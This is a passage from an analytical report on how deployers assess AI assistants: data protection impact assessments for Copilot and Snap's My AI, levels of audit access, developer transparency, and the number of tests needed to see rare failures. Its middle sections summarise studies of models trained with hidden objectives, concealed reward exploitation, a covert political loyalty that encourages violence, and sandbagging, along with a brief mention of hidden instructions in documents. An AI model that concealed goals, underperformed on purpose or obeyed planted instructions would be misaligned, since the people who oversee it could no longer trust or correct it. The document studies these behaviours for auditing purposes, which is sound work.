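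The assessment concluded that effective measures could reduce the overall risk to low to medium, so there was no duty to consult the Danish regulator. The data protection officer's comments include a section on the assessment's dependence on organisational measures. This dependence matters a great deal for false answers. Training and checking may reduce the number that reach a citizen, but a low rating then depends on how attentive officials are, which is as hard to estimate as the model's failure rate.

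Most of the document is about law. The analysis of lawfulness takes up about 120 pages, while the entry on false answers takes up about five, and no chapter is devoted to testing Copilot's output. The document also has a separate discussion of the accuracy principle, about 16 pages long, and it includes plans for continuing audits of Microsoft's processes. But a housing agency could not learn from these audits how often Copilot gets its claimants' files wrong.

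The document leaves local testing to the individual authorities, each of which must add an analysis of its own use and consult its own data protection officer. This is sensible because a central body cannot know every local file system. However, a busy authority may see 245 pages and assume that somebody has already done the testing.

### Smaller assessments and shared templates

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is a Microsoft customer and has assessed Copilot in that role. Its draft assessment (ICO, 2024) covered a pilot of about 30 users and aimed to consider the new data protection effects of switching on Copilot and Graph. For more detail on the product and on GDPR questions, it refers readers to Microsoft's own documents, attached as appendices.

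New Zealand's Public Service Commission set its ratings differently. The version history in its *PSC M365 Copilot Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) records comments from legal staff and the privacy officer, then a workshop with senior managers "to establish ratings". A workshop is a good way to make managers take responsibility for a risk, but it cannot show how often Copilot makes things up unless someone brings test results.

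| Assessment of Copilot | Length | What the authors worked from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, December 2024 and September 2025 | 213 and 217 pages | Network recordings, questions to Copilot, talks with Microsoft | Advice against use, then advice to use it with restraint |
| Denmark, February 2026 | 245 pages | Three defined uses, Microsoft's terms, legal analysis | Lawful for those uses; low to medium risk |
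| ICO, 2024 | 169 pages, in draft | Plans for a small pilot, with Microsoft's documents attached | Draft for a pilot |
| New Zealand, April 2026 | About 16 pages | Internal reviews and a ratings workshop | Approved |

The outcomes are not directly comparable because the assessors considered different uses at different times and each chose their own scale. The Danish rating of "low to medium" and the Dutch rating of "medium" may reflect the same opinion of Copilot.

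NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* is a data protection impact assessment that health and care organisations can adapt. It advises them to review different uses separately because the risk varies. The NHS's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* for Copilot Chat covers a different version, which works from what users type, upload or have open in their browser. An organisation that borrows an assessment therefore has to check which version of Copilot it describes.

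### When the supplier writes the first draft

Microsoft also offers a DPIA template. The June 2025 version for public bodies broadly follows a sample form from Ireland's data protection regulator (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft warns that the template is not legal advice and that customers remain responsible for their own DPIAs. The template also includes sample purposes for using Copilot, written in the customer's voice.

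There is a reasonable case for a template from Microsoft, because Microsoft knows where the data goes and a small agency would otherwise spend weeks extracting the same facts from product documentation. Data protection officers told the EDPS that they struggled to get help from contractors before signing a contract, and a published template provides some of that help to anyone who asks. An agency with no privacy staff will probably describe the processing better with the template than without it.

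Relying on Microsoft's sample text is a problem in the parts of the assessment that require judgement, where an agency is supposed to decide why it needs Copilot and whether a less intrusive tool would do. An agency that keeps the sample purpose records its supplier's reason for buying the product as its own. It could also copy the sample risks, and Microsoft has little commercial reason to suggest that customers look for failures beyond the well-known ones.

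Agencies that start from Microsoft's template will also tend to share its omissions. Templates from NHS England or the Danish government carry the same risk, although neither organisation profits from selling Copilot.

SURF's principles require independent and impartial research, but Meulenkamp and Kappetijn also described working towards a document that SURF, its members and the vendor all support. The vendor can correct factual errors and is more likely to make changes it has agreed to, but it may also press for gentler wording. Publication limits the effect of gentler wording, because outsiders can at least read the reasons behind each rating.

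A simple safeguard would be to let the supplier describe the product but have someone else write the risks and the tests. SURF has also asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data and incorrect filtering. Complaints from many institutions could reveal a pattern that no single institution would notice. However, they will not give a failure rate, because users report only the errors they spot and SURF would also need to know how many answers Copilot gave.

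### A new model in an assessed product

Microsoft is due to enable Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot by default on 9 December 2026, according to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026). It is also bringing them within its EU Data Boundary, under which it keeps customers' data in Europe. This is largely good for privacy, but the change of models makes tests on the earlier ones a weaker guide to the false answers users will now see.

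The five papers with one source illustrate the problem. Claude might do better on that question and worse on another, and the assessors would have to repeat the test to find out. This would take little time if they kept their questions and the ten articles. An assessment that only names hallucination as a risk is too general to need correcting when the model changes.

The contract changes as well. The Danish DPIA relied on Microsoft's data protection terms of September 2025, which Microsoft updated on 1 November 2026, as Dr. Datenschutz's *Microsoft 365* explains. The DPIA had listed this kind of change as one of its 11 risks. In October 2026, a Danish lawyer argued in Computerworld's *AI har ændret alt* (2026) that organisations needed a new risk assessment for Copilot even if they had done one recently.

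### Snap's My AI

Public bodies assessing Copilot mostly had time to think before launching it widely. Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, moved much faster. It began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched a chatbot called My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February. Snap built My AI on OpenAI's models, so it was a deployer like the housing agency, though it had far more engineers.

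The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes how My AI worked. Snap sent each question to OpenAI with some of the user's earlier questions, an indication of whether the user was aged 13 to 17, the user's city if location sharing was on, and Snap's own instructions for the chatbot. Snap then checked the answer against a list of forbidden terms. Certain questions triggered vetted information and self-help resources.

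This arrangement gave Snap an advantage over a Copilot customer. Snap's engineers could send OpenAI the same question with and without their instructions and read the answer before the filter processed it, so they were well placed to learn whether a bad answer came from the model or from something Snap had added.

Snap completed its first DPIA on 24 February 2023, three days before it launched My AI. It completed a second on 13 April, six days before the chatbot became available to every UK user. The ICO met Snap the day after that wider release and later asked informally for the DPIA. Snap declined to share it at that stage, describing it as a "live document", so the ICO formally demanded it on 19 May. Two further versions date from May.

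While only subscribers could use My AI, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35.5% of its daily users in the UK, compared with about 25.5% of daily active subscribers in March. The first four DPIAs illustrated the feature with a user looking for the best Mexican food in town.

In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary notice proposing to stop Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until it had done a proper DPIA. The ICO provisionally found that, in the first four versions of its DPIA, Snap had not adequately described the processing or considered how generative AI changed it. Nor had Snap properly assessed the targeting of teenagers for marketing, the large-scale handling of sensitive data, or whether users would understand what happened to their information. The ICO also found that Snap had not explained why it removed a warning against sharing confidential information with the chatbot.

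These serious omissions mostly concern what users told My AI. The provisional findings did not depend on whether the chatbot's replies were true or suitable for a fourteen-year-old. A regulator applying Article 35 naturally begins with the data, and a company that wants to satisfy the regulator will too.

In all four DPIAs, Snap recorded the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and accepted, which should have led it to consult the ICO before launch. Snap replied that the "high" rating was a mistake. A senior executive stated that the risk had been judged medium at meetings in late February, and that nobody on the team noticed the wrong entry as it was copied from one version to the next.

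The ICO noted that this error was inconsistent with Snap's description of its process as rigorous, but accepted the explanation. If the explanation is right, the people who decided to launch My AI were not relying on the form, because it contradicted their decision and they did not notice. Snap would then have treated the rating that determines whether a regulator is told about a project as a clerical detail, so the low and medium ratings in other published DPIAs should be read with caution.

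Snap delivered a fifth DPIA on 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the launch. It described the processing in much more detail, considered teenagers separately and explained how far each measure would reduce each risk. In May 2024 the ICO decided that this version complied with the law and that Snap had not breached the duty to consult. The ICO did not decide whether the rest of Snap's data processing for My AI was lawful.

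The investigation led to changes. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) lists parental supervision through a "Family Centre", privacy notices for younger users, content filtering by age group and controls on using the chatbot for homework. Snap could make all of these changes itself, without changing OpenAI's model. The ICO imposed no fine, but the law firm DAC Beachcroft reported that the ICO said the case should be "a warning shot for industry".

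### How far the assessors got

Of these assessors, the Dutch team came closest to detecting a model failure. It saw Copilot invent papers and misattribute material, but it published no failure rate and would have struggled to trace the errors to the model because it could not switch off the filters. The Danish assessors identified false answers and bias as risks and thought seriously about why human review might fail, but testing the output was not central to their work.

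Snap's fifth DPIA satisfied the ICO because it described the processing in depth and gave a structured analysis of risks and measures. A company can do all of that on paper, so it can meet the legal standard by naming risks without testing the model for them. Snap could have tested for them by querying the model directly, but the first four versions of its DPIA had not even described the processing adequately.

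Observation does not always require a large budget. The network recordings in the Dutch assessment took specialist skill, but asking the question that exposed the five papers took only a small set of documents and someone who knew what was in them. The housing agency could do the same with ten case files and an officer who had read them.

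## What a deployer can learn about a model it did not build

The agency can go beyond such a spot check by testing the model in other ways or reading what the developer has written about it. How much it can learn depends on what the supplier and the upstream developer let it see.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what an auditor can reach. Black-box access lets an auditor give the model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine its weights and activations and fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer made the model, such as training data, documentation and internal test results. For a deployer, it helps to split black-box access in two, because a finished product and a direct connection to the model expose different things.

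| Access | What the agency could do | Failures it could expose | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product interface | Type questions into the finished assistant | Common failures, whatever their cause | Every customer |
| Programming interface (API) | Send the same text to the model without the supplier's search, instructions or filters | Failures of the model itself | Suppliers, and deployers that know the model and version |
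| Weights | Read activations, fine-tune the model | Dormant abilities and some concealed behaviour | Everyone if the developer publishes the weights, otherwise the developer |
| Training data and records | Search the data, read internal test results | Faults in the data, and failures the developer already knows about | The developer and any auditors it invites |

A Copilot customer can reach the model only through the product interface, whereas Snap could query OpenAI's model directly. A supplier that runs a downloaded model could give the weights to a housing agency, but few housing agencies employ anyone who could use them.

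In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading commercial models worked mostly with black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough. An auditor cannot try every input and has to guess which ones matter. A finite set of queries can reveal a failure, but finding none does not prove, without further assumptions, that the model has none.

They illustrated the point with sycophancy. An auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics, but can only prompt it, has to collect conversations and look for pandering. If the auditor could also see the activations, they could check whether the model's internal state distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, the model can hardly be tailoring its answers to their politics. This reasoning is sound, but a capable model probably does distinguish them, so the check would seldom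 rule out pandering.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it gives evidence about the specific system in use, works whatever the system's internal design, and involves repeated queries that are easy to run. This is compatible with the view that black-box access is insufficient, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. But the paper overstates the reliability of the results when it describes them as guaranteed to match behaviour in practice. That holds only if the agency tests the configuration its staff will use and the supplier does not change it afterwards.

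### Searching for a planted behaviour

It is hard to measure what auditors miss in an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a fault themselves. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring that developers use to reward good answers, and then to conceal this aim. Four teams with different levels of access to the model searched for the aim without knowing what it was.

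*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams auditing a model found its hidden aim. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can interpret, could recover the aim. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. The result shows that a skilled audit can succeed, but one model and four teams are too few to show how much internal access helps.

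Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to disclose it. Some behaviours resemble failures that could occur in ordinary office work, such as flattering users, agreeing with them when they are wrong, or inventing citations. They told the agent that each model had a planted behaviour, and the agent questioned the model and submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the agent made 16 runs for each combination of model and tool set.

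| Tools the agent had besides ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A second AI that writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A second AI that sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
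| Internal access, used to steer the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without looking inside the model, and no tool that read or altered activations matched them. This is good evidence that behavioural testing has improved since Casper and colleagues wrote. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them.

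Internal access did help in some cases. When a model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight using sparse autoencoders. But it succeeded in 15 runs when an AI wrote many openings for the model's answers. For a deployer, lacking access to the weights may therefore matter less than lacking varied and well-chosen questions.

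A housing agency could do less than these figures suggest. Even the agent with no extra tools could write the model's system prompt, which a customer of a finished product usually cannot do. The best tools also need control over the format of the conversation, for instance to make the model write the user's side of it, and an officer with a text box lacks that control. The agent did worst on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. On these models, it succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on average, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

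Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model, whereas a fault from ordinary training could be more diffuse. But commercial models are not trained to hide that they have invented a debt, so an agency that checks summaries against files should catch that failure at higher rates than these.

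A standard set of tests can narrow an auditor's attention. Petri tests a model through longer conversations. An agent given its summaries recognised the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but recognised excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often and pursued the summaries' themes. A deployer that works through a supplier's checklist could easily focus too narrowly in the same way.

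Some behaviours appear only under conditions that an auditor would have to guess. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to favour one politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage when a user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician, and otherwise behaved normally. They gave this encouragement in about 70% of conversations with such users, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those where the views favoured somebody else.

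Using five fixed prompting techniques, an auditor who did not know which politician to ask about found nothing in any of the models, even when the auditor knew the condition. When the auditor knew the politician's identity, the best technique for the three models succeeded in 17% of attempts. More flexible auditing with Petri drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations when the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. However, the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of conversations before its loyalty training, so the Petri results were poor evidence of a planted loyalty.

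Searching the training data worked much better, but no customer of a commercial product could do it. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from the data for signs of trouble. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were more common.

Access to a model's internals does not guarantee that a deployer will detect a safety failure. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that auditors could not reliably identify models that hid their abilities, even when they could inspect and retrain the models.

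A housing agency is unlikely to encounter a politically sabotaged assistant, but ordinary failures can also depend on narrow conditions. For example, the assistant might confuse payments only when a claimant has two surnames and a previous address in the same street. The agency would test for that combination only if it had a reason to, and the developer's records are one place to look for such reasons.

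### What developers pass on

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. The developer must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, its architecture and size, the formats it accepts, and information about the data used for training and testing.

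Annex XII does not list test results. Annex XI, which covers the documentation that regulators can request, lists evaluation results only for the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". A supplier could therefore receive everything on the Annex XII list and still not know how often the model invents facts, although the supplier could argue that the developer has to explain this limitation. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model carries systemic risk.

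Many developers also publish system cards, reports on a model's design and testing before release. These can contain findings that no customer could reach alone. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) cites the system card for Claude 4, in which Anthropic disclosed that an early version of the model had repeated falsehoods invented by its predecessor, Claude 3, because Claude 3's output had accidentally entered the training data. A deployer might have noticed the false statements, but only someone with the training data could have found their origin.

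Companies differ widely in how much they disclose about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure questions. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall must come from changes to the questions, since 55 were new and the researchers made others stricter. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions. AI21 Labs scored 66, Amazon 39, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

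For a deployer the total matters less than what a company discloses about testing:

| Information | Companies that disclose it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the capability tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests carried out before release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
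| Evidence of how well safety measures work | 3 |

The overlap matters because a model trained on the test questions may answer them from memory and then do worse on new ones. Hong and colleagues found that question-and-answer pairs from TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics problems, were in both the training data and the evaluation of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Nemotron 3. When nobody outside the company can rule out such overlap, a high published score is weaker evidence of how well the model will perform on the agency's case files.

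The index covers flagship models from the first half of 2025. Developers have since replaced those models, and their disclosures may have changed too. The index also depends on companies' cooperation. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, declined, so it has no score. But Copilot uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the four companies that published risk tests, and its customers should look first at those companies.

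### Whether any of it reaches the deployer

Article 53 requires the upstream developer to give information about the model to the company that integrates it into a product. Here that company is the housing agency's supplier, and Article 53 doesn't oblige the supplier to pass the information on. Article 13 will require the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks, but a general office assistant is not a high-risk system. The agency will mostly get what the developer has published and what the agency's contract requires the supplier to provide.

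A useful contract would require the supplier to name the model and its exact version, pass on the developer's test results and known limitations, and announce any change of model in advance. Some suppliers would struggle to comply. Wan and colleagues found no published protocol for model versions at six of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral. They warn that businesses building on these companies' models may not know which version they are using.

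The developer may not know everything about its own model either. Hong and colleagues used technical reports to trace 15 families of models by hand back to the datasets, websites and other models that had influenced them. They recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps from the finished model. In 14 of the 15 families, some dependencies led back to an unnamed source. Unnamed sources were relatively more common for models whose weights are not public.

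A developer can lose track of where its training data came from, as happened with OLMo 3, one of the most openly documented models. Its developers avoided building directly on Meta's Llama models because of the licence, but they used prompts from a dataset that drew on a second dataset, which contained prompts rewritten by Llama 3.1. A factual error or a bias could also reach a model through a chain of datasets like this.

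The ancestry that models share matters more to a housing agency than a chart of the 681 components behind OLMo 3, which would be of little use to it. Hong and colleagues found artefacts from OpenAI among the ancestors of many competitors' models, and all but one of the 15 model families relied partly on closed models. Two assistants built on different models could therefore repeat the same error, so changing supplier may not remove it.

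The maps also stop at the finished model. This affects deployers because the maps do not cover what a supplier adds or whether the supplier tells its customers anything.

### Checking that the developer used data lawfully

European data protection law gives deployers one reason to ask about a model's origins. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considered cases where a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data and another organisation then uses it. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB says the deployer should make an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer broke the law, considering where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The EDPB expects more detail where the deployer's use creates greater risks for people.

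If a model is anonymous, meaning that the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant, and the deployer's own processing is lawful, then unlawful training should not affect the deployer's later use of the model. But a deployer can hardly establish anonymity by itself. It would have to rely on the developer's account or hire someone to try to extract personal data from the model.

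The housing agency could search for decisions against the developer, read the summary of training content that Article 53 requires the developer to publish, and send the supplier written questions. It could also ask for a contractual assurance, though a company's own declaration is not conclusive. These steps might take a few days and would identify a model that a regulator had already ruled against.

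An agency's impact assessment would rarely uncover a new infringement in how a model was trained. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they studied disclosed nothing about the size, languages or subject matter of their training data and gave outsiders no access to it. With so little to examine, an agency can often honestly report only that it found no evidence of unlawful training, which is a much weaker claim than saying the training was lawful.

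The check also has almost no bearing on how the model behaves, because it covers only the model's legal history. A developer could obtain every document lawfully and still produce a model that invents debts, so an agency that files the result under "model reviewed" overstates what it checked.

### When the developer's tests are enough

For some failures, a deployer should not have to investigate the model. The developer has the weights, the training data and specialist staff, and it would be wasteful for thousands of agencies to repeat its work badly. For example, if a developer has tested with experts whether its model gives useful instructions for making a chemical weapon, a housing agency has nothing to add.

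Relying on published results makes sense for an agency only if they cover the version it will use and describe the method well enough for an expert to judge. Outside testing would also make the results more credible. Five of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored name the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks.

The results must also apply to the agency's own work. Brännström and colleagues warn against the "framing trap", a term from earlier research for inferring that a whole system is fair or compliant because one component passed a test. A model may summarise English news articles accurately but do worse on a Danish case file with scanned letters and handwritten notes.

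Users and tools can also take a model outside its tested range. Test questions are usually clear and neutral, whereas an officer in a hurry may mention a suspicion and press the assistant when its answer is tentative. A developer that tested the model only in conversation, without tools, does not know what it does when it can send email and reads a landlord's document that contains hidden instructions.

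The agency can estimate how much the untested part matters:

overall failure rate = (share of work covered × rate on that work) + (share not covered × rate on the rest)

Suppose the developer's tests resemble 70% of the agency's work and show false statements in 0.5% of summaries. If the rate is the same on the other 30%, the overall rate is 0.5%. If the rate there is 5%, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.85%, almost four times as high. The agency can use the developer's figure for the 70% and concentrate its own testing on the untested 30%.

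Deciding whether the developer's tests cover a case takes judgement, and a supplier that wants to close the sale will count doubtful cases as covered. The agency should ask officers to decide instead, by comparing real files with the developer's description of its tests.

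## How many tests it takes to see a rare failure

When an agency tests the assistant on its own files, the number of files it needs depends on how often the failure occurs. Some failures are too rare to show up in a few hundred tests but common enough to harm someone every week once the whole agency uses the assistant.

### The detection formula

If a failure occurs in a share p of interactions, a single test misses it with probability 1 − p. When the tests are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

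P(seen at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the agency must run enough tests to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The short form works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

If the assistant invents a debt in 2% of summaries, about 150 tests give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If it does so once in 10,000 summaries, 500 tests give only a 4.9% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000 tests. In use, 1,000 officers making 20 requests a day each would reach a million requests in 50 working days, and about 100 of the answers would contain an invented debt.

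Conversely, when n tests find no failures, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. At that confidence level, 500 clean tests rule out rates above 0.6%, but not a rate of 0.1%, or one in 1,000. Drug researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them not to conclude from zero events that a treatment is harmless, and tells them to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. An impact assessment that reports no false statements in testing is hard to interpret without similar details.

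Seeing a failure also takes fewer tests than measuring its rate. Ten failures in 500 tests suggest a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 3.6%. An agency that accepts no more than 1.5% would still not know whether to buy the product.

### A pilot of 30 people, and 50 deployers

A pilot produces far more interactions than a test session. Suppose 30 people, about as many as the ICO planned for its Copilot pilot, each make 20 requests a day for 40 working days. That is 24,000 requests, and a failure with a rate of one in 10,000 requests would have a 91% chance of occurring at least once.

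A pilot reveals a failure only if somebody notices it. If users recognise only one occurrence in ten, the rate of recognised failures is one in 100,000, and the chance that the pilot reveals the problem falls to 21%.

Deployers would be more likely to see the failure if they pooled their results. If 50 of them ran 500 tests each, they would have 25,000 tests and a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. On average it would occur two or three times, so most of the 50 would never see it. A deployer that saw it once would estimate a rate of one in 500, which is twenty times too high, and would need the combined results to correct that estimate.

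These calculations assume that every interaction has the same chance of failing, that one failure does not make another more or less likely, that the tests resemble real use, and that the model stays the same. The 92% also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they recognised only one in ten, as the pilot's users did, the pooled chance would be 22%.

### What breaks the formula

Running more tests does not help if none of them contains the trigger for a failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure in OpenAI's models, which it calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. An agency that tested the assistant with web search switched off would not have seen this.

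Correctly guessing what triggers a failure can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to see it. Suppose one file in 1,000 has a claimant with two surnames and a previous address in the same street, and the assistant mixes up payments in 10% of those files. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, so random testing would need about 30,000 files for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. An officer who suspected the cause and collected 30 files with those features would have a 96% chance.

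Repeating similar prompts lowers the chance of seeing a rare failure. In this example, testing 500 different files gives the usual 4.9% chance. Running ten files 50 times each is also 500 tests, but the chance drops to about 1%, because the ten files probably won't include one of the dangerous kind.

Real models can be very sensitive to wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied how small open models answer harmful requests. When the request was how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B had about a one in seven million chance of giving a harmful answer. They then had another model reword the question 25 times without trying to trick Llama, and the worst version raised the chance to about one in 700. A tester who repeated only the original wording thousands of times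 would probably have seen no harmful answers and missed the much higher risk from rewording.

Asking each question once is not enough either. Llama's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 such requests, but when researchers drew 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An agency that can run only 500 tests should probably spread them over as many different files as it can and repeat tests only on files that look risky.

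Tests of long tasks should cover the whole task. If an assistant works through a case in 200 steps and each step has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, about 2% of cases will contain an error. An agency that tested single steps would find an error rate of only 0.01%, even though its claimants experience whole cases. It would also miss errors that build up, for example when the assistant misreads a date early on and calculates every later payment from it.

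### How well people notice wrong answers

The assumption that users recognise one failure in ten is close to what some experiments have found. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants had an online textbook, a search engine and a small bonus for reporting problems. On average they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Some saw no need to check an answer that did not conflict with what they already believed.

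People spot errors better when asked directly whether there is one. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed each of 800 people one model's reasoning about a moral situation and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. Participants flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the error-free explanations. A confident tone made them less likely to spot errors.

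Omissions matter to a housing agency because a summary that leaves out a claimant's disability contains no false sentence for an officer to question.

Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but not reliably. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group given correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while the group given recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a larger effect among 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

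A trial of a medical model called AMIE had a more encouraging result. Cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses, and *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that they usually identified the hallucinations. The doctors were working in their own specialty on detailed cases. An officer who has just read the claimant's file is in a similar position, but one who uses the assistant instead of reading the file is more like the statistics learners.

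None of these people were housing officers, so the figures can only suggest a range for the 30-person pilot:

| Share of failures that users recognise | Where the figure comes from | Chance that the pilot reveals a one in 10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Assumption in the example | 21% |
| 15% | Learners using the statistics chatbot | 30% |
| 39% | Omissions, when asked directly | 61% |
| 66% | Invented details, when asked directly | 80% |

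### Using a model as the grader

Nobody at a housing agency will read 30,000 summaries. Another language model could grade them, but model graders also make mistakes, often by accepting wrong answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), model graders at their default settings accepted between 18% and 55% of wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), accepting a wrong answer accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small graders. In some of the mathematics examples in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the grader identified the student's key error but still gave too many marks.

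Adding a second grader helps less than one might hope. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models marked 84 items on which one automated judge had made confident errors. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected total of about 121.

Results depend heavily on the task. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader of answers to legal questions passed only about 3% of the answers that human raters considered wrong, but it also rejected 15% of those they considered correct. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 summaries, an officer would have to check about 1,500 good summaries for every bad one at that false alarm rate. A rate of 1% would still leave 100 good summaries to check. After a few dozen false alarms, the officer may well stop reading carefully.

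Model graders are therefore most useful for picking out answers with common kinds of error from a large set. The agency can measure how well its grader works by planting known errors in some summaries, as it would to test its officers.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Researchers have tried to estimate how often rare failures occur without waiting for them to happen. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic. They estimated the probability that a prompt would produce a failure, instead of recording whether it did. A prompt that gives a safe answer today might give a harmful one in 0.1% of attempts, and knowing that probability is useful even if the tester never sees the harmful answer.

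The method then uses the riskiest prompts in the sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate, for example, the height of a once-a-century flood, suggests that their probabilities should rise in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. For the riskiest prompt, −ln(probability) should shrink by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

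Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1%. The values of −ln(probability) are 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the value by two thirds. If that pattern continues, the value is 3.07 for 10,000 prompts, a probability of about 4.6%, and 2.05 for 100,000 prompts, a probability of about 13%. The real method fits a line through the ten riskiest prompts instead of using two points.

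To get the chance of at least one failure in actual use, Jones and colleagues give each prompt its own probability:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the detection formula without the assumption that every interaction is equally risky.

The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they started from 1,000 prompts. That may be accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but it is hardly precise enough for an agency to enter in a risk table as a likelihood.

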